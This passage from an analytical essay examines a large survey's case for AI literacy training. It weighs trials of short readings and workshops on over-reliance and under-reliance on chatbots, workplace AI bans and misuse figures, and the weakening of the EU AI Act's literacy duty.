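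The researchers think employers should teach staff to use AI well and to question its output, and should make this part of everyday work, including induction, projects and performance reviews. Among employees whose organisation uses AI, only about half in advanced economies say it offers training in responsible use, compared with about 70% in emerging economies. The researchers also want employees to feel safe telling managers how they use AI, because managers can't oversee AI use that staff hide from them.

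Gillespie and KPMG recommend that schools and universities include AI literacy and the critical evaluation of AI in the curriculum, starting early. They don't think banning AI is viable, and suggest assessing students with oral exams or problems solved in class. Only half of students say their institution has policies or training to support responsible use.

These recommendations don't specify how long training should last, what it should cost or how to check whether it worked, so they could justify a half-hour video or a year-long course.

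### Trust that matches reliability

Gillespie and colleagues want people's trust in AI to match how reliable a system is for the task at hand, and write that "high levels of trust and use of AI are not simply end goals". They also caution against treating the lower trust in advanced economies as a deficit, since it may be a rational response to weak regulation and low AI literacy.

Elsewhere, though, Gillespie and her colleagues list public and employee education among the ways to "strengthen trust and acceptance". Strengthening trust can conflict with making it appropriate, since a course could make people keener to use an unreliable tool.

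When people's trust in AI doesn't match its reliability, they may accept output that is wrong (*over-reliance*) or reject output that is right (*under-reliance*). Good training should reduce one problem without making the other worse, since someone who ignores AI altogether never over-relies on it but loses all its correct answers. The survey can't show how common either problem is, because it measured people's willingness to rely on AI and not whether the output they relied on was right.

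### The argument in premises

The case for investment can be set out as follows:

1. AI literacy is low.
2. People with more AI literacy use AI better.
3. Training raises AI literacy, including the skills that lead to better use.
4. Therefore, governments, employers and education providers should fund training.

The survey supports the first premise fairly well. Only 39% of respondents have had any training, and about half rate their knowledge as low. Whether this is *too* low depends on what people need to know, which varies with how they use AI.

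Support for the second premise is mixed. Employees who rate their literacy higher report more critical engagement, but trained employees also report more complacent use. Some outside research measures the quality of people's decisions more directly. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite a study by Horowitz and Kahn in which people with more background knowledge of AI tended to be less prone to relying on it too much or too little.

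The survey does not test the third premise. Trained people rate their literacy higher, but they may have done so before they took a course. Evidence from outside the survey is especially valuable on this point because KPMG has a commercial interest in training.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that training be a better use of the money than alternatives such as giving employees secure AI tools or monitoring AI systems more closely. Confidence in laws and institutions predicts trust much more strongly than education does, so education would be an odd place to start if the goal were only to raise trust. The case for education is better if the goal is careful use, but then it depends on whether training changes what people do.

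### Trials of AI literacy training

Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 final-year students from Estonian high schools to read one of two texts. The control text briefly introduced ChatGPT. The training text also explained how ChatGPT works, showed examples of its mistakes and gave advice on using it. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the training text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

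The students then attempted eight maths puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong half the time. Students could accept the solution or reject it and choose an answer themselves.

Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19% in the control group, which was a significant difference. Overall, they judged ChatGPT's solutions correctly about 57% of the time, compared with about 62% for the control group. The text seems to have made students warier but no better at spotting errors.

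This is weak evidence that such training fails, because the study was small. The 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru think even a larger study would probably not find a large effect, but their data can't rule one out.

The rise in under-reliance is also hard to interpret, because some of it could have been a healthy wish to check ChatGPT's work. To discourage students from rejecting every solution automatically, Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the options shown after a rejection. A student who rejected a correct solution in order to work through the puzzle therefore could not choose the right answer. Outside the study, the same student might have reached ChatGPT's answer independently and accepted it.

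Two earlier experiments had better results, according to Puppart and Aru. Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short warning that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a five-minute text. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a real chatbot. Chiang and Yin's warning was also more specific, and knowing when an AI system is likely to be wrong is probably more useful than knowing that it sometimes is.

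Practice may work better than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how chatbots work and fail, then practised in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 of whom had attended the workshop, each solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of half of the prompts without telling the pupils.

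| Outcome | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils from the workshop asked follow-up questions about twice as often, which was the biggest change. Their scores were only slightly higher. The difference for complete prompts was not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that the workshop made pupils reject good prompts. But they also weren't significantly better overall at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, so some of the change may have come from pupils being warier in general.

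If so, the wariness did less harm than in Estonia. When pupils in the control group replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored about four points out of 20 lower than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils' answers were no worse when they did the same. Among workshop pupils who accepted incomplete prompts, those who asked follow-up questions tended to write better answers. Estonian students who doubted a screenshot could only reject it, whereas the French pupils could ask the chatbot again and had practised doing so.

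An important weakness of the French study is that Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomly assigning pupils. They had no measure of pupils' prior ability in science. They also had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The control group had only one session, so it could not lose pupils in this way. If the absent pupils were less able or less motivated, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

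The two school studies also show why self-ratings are a poor way to judge training. The Estonian students who read the longer text were more likely to say they had learned how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but their decisions did not clearly improve. In France, pupils' behaviour changed but their answers to a questionnaire about AI barely did, and their scores on it had almost no correlation with the quality of their work (r = .01). The questionnaire mostly covered attitudes, such as whether AI is useful, so it isn't a direct test of Gillespie and colleagues' AI efficacy scale. Still, a survey based on self-ratings could easily make a useless course look effective or fail to detect the benefits of a good one.

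Training can also improve some parts of AI literacy and not others. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about language models by role-playing how the models are trained scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). They scored clearly higher on data, programming and AI concepts, but about the same on AI ethics and on recognising attempts by AI to persuade them. An employer who wants staff to notice ethical problems, for example, can't assume that a course on how AI works will teach them to.

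Completing a course also does not prove that someone has learned from it. KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat on an internal course about AI, The Irish Times reported in *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). The firm identified 28 employees who had misused AI in internal tests that financial year, according to Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000 for Using AI to Cheat in Training*.

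This evidence makes the third premise plausible for training that lets people practise on realistic tasks, but doubtful for a few minutes of general reading. The workshop was also much longer than the reading, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from practice rather than the extra time. Both school studies used ungraded tasks and tested students within two days of the training, so they don't show whether staff facing a deadline would still check AI output a year after a course.

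### Who would take up training

In the 2025 survey, 83% of respondents wanted to learn more about AI, with national figures ranging from 97% in Nigeria to 59% in Australia. People with greater AI knowledge and efficacy tended to be more interested in learning (r = .48). Gillespie and colleagues describe this as a virtuous cycle for people who already know about AI, and warn that others may fall further behind.

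Among high earners, 92% are interested in learning about AI, compared with 42% of low earners. High earners are also much more likely to have had training already. If governments offered free courses to everyone, the people who need them least might be the most likely to enrol.

The 42% may not be reliable, however. Low earners make up 15% of the sample, middle earners 72% and high earners 13%. For the overall figure to be 83%, interest among middle earners would have to be:

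(83 − 0.15 × 42 − 0.13 × 92) ÷ 0.72 ≈ 90%

Middle earners would then be almost as interested as high earners and more than twice as interested as low earners. This is strange because middle earners fall well between the other two groups on AI training, knowledge and efficacy. The researchers may have used a different cut-off for the income groups, or one of the figures may be wrong. Low earners are probably less interested, but the true gap could be much smaller than 50 points.

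Saying one is interested in a course is also much easier than taking it. Even in Puppart and Aru's experiment, where the training took a few minutes, five students spent less than 30 seconds on the text. Training during paid working hours would probably reach more people than evening courses, though it wouldn't reach the 28% of respondents who don't work.

Some people may also have little use for training. Of the employees who never intentionally use AI at work, 58% said it isn't helpful, required or used for their job, while only 14% said they don't understand how to use it. Some of the 58% may not know what AI could do for them, but many are presumably right about their own work.

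### Workplace rules and bans

The survey appears to suggest that setting clear rules, which might be a cheaper alternative to training, doesn't work. Misuse such as uploading company data to public tools was about twice as common among AI users whose employer banned generative AI (67%) as among those whose employer had no policy (33%).

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that bans "may be ineffective" and that a policy alone doesn't guarantee compliance. The second point is clearly right, since more than half of AI users covered by a policy reported not complying. But the figures don't show that bans fail, let alone that rules cause misuse.

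The comparison leaves out everyone who obeys a ban by not using AI. For example, a company with 100 employees might ban generative AI and still have 20 employees who use it. If 67% of them misuse it, that is about 13 people. A company of the same size with no policy might have 60 users, and if 33% of them misuse it, that is about 20 people. The ban would have reduced misuse, even though the rate among the remaining users is twice as high. These usage figures are invented, but some effect of this kind is likely wherever a ban persuades cautious employees to stop. Employees under a ban are also an unusual group, since only 6% of employees said that their employer had one.

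Employers with AI policies differ from those without them in other ways. A bank has more sensitive data than a café, so it has more reason to write a policy and its staff have more opportunities to upload something they shouldn't. To measure a policy's effect, researchers could track misuse in a large organisation that introduces one in some departments before others.

Many employees don't seem to know their employer's rules on AI. Nearly one in five (19%) didn't know whether their employer had a policy on generative AI, and 56% of those who use AI at work had done so without knowing whether it was allowed. Explaining the rules would be much simpler than teaching employees how AI works. Better tools from employers could also help, since 70% of employees who use AI at work use free public tools, while only 42% use tools their employer provides. Some employees may upload confidential documents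 to public chatbots because they have no approved alternative, which a course on AI would not fix.

### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. To reduce the administrative burden, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace this duty with mere encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

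The duty survived in a weaker form. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 569 to 45 for a set of amendments, one of which required providers of AI systems to help improve their staff's AI literacy. The vote covered the whole set, so it doesn't measure support for the literacy duty alone. The final regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in digital regulation.

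KI-Campus, a German platform for online AI courses, explains in *EU AI Act* (2026) that organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy, but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. KI-Campus welcomed this change. It makes the law easier to follow, since few employers could guarantee what every employee knows. But an employer could probably now comply by providing training that doesn't work.

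Gillespie and colleagues finished collecting their data a few weeks before the original duty took effect. At that time, EU members such as Hungary and Germany had some of the lowest training rates in the survey. A new survey could show whether those rates have risen, but researchers would need to test people's skills to find out whether the training helped.
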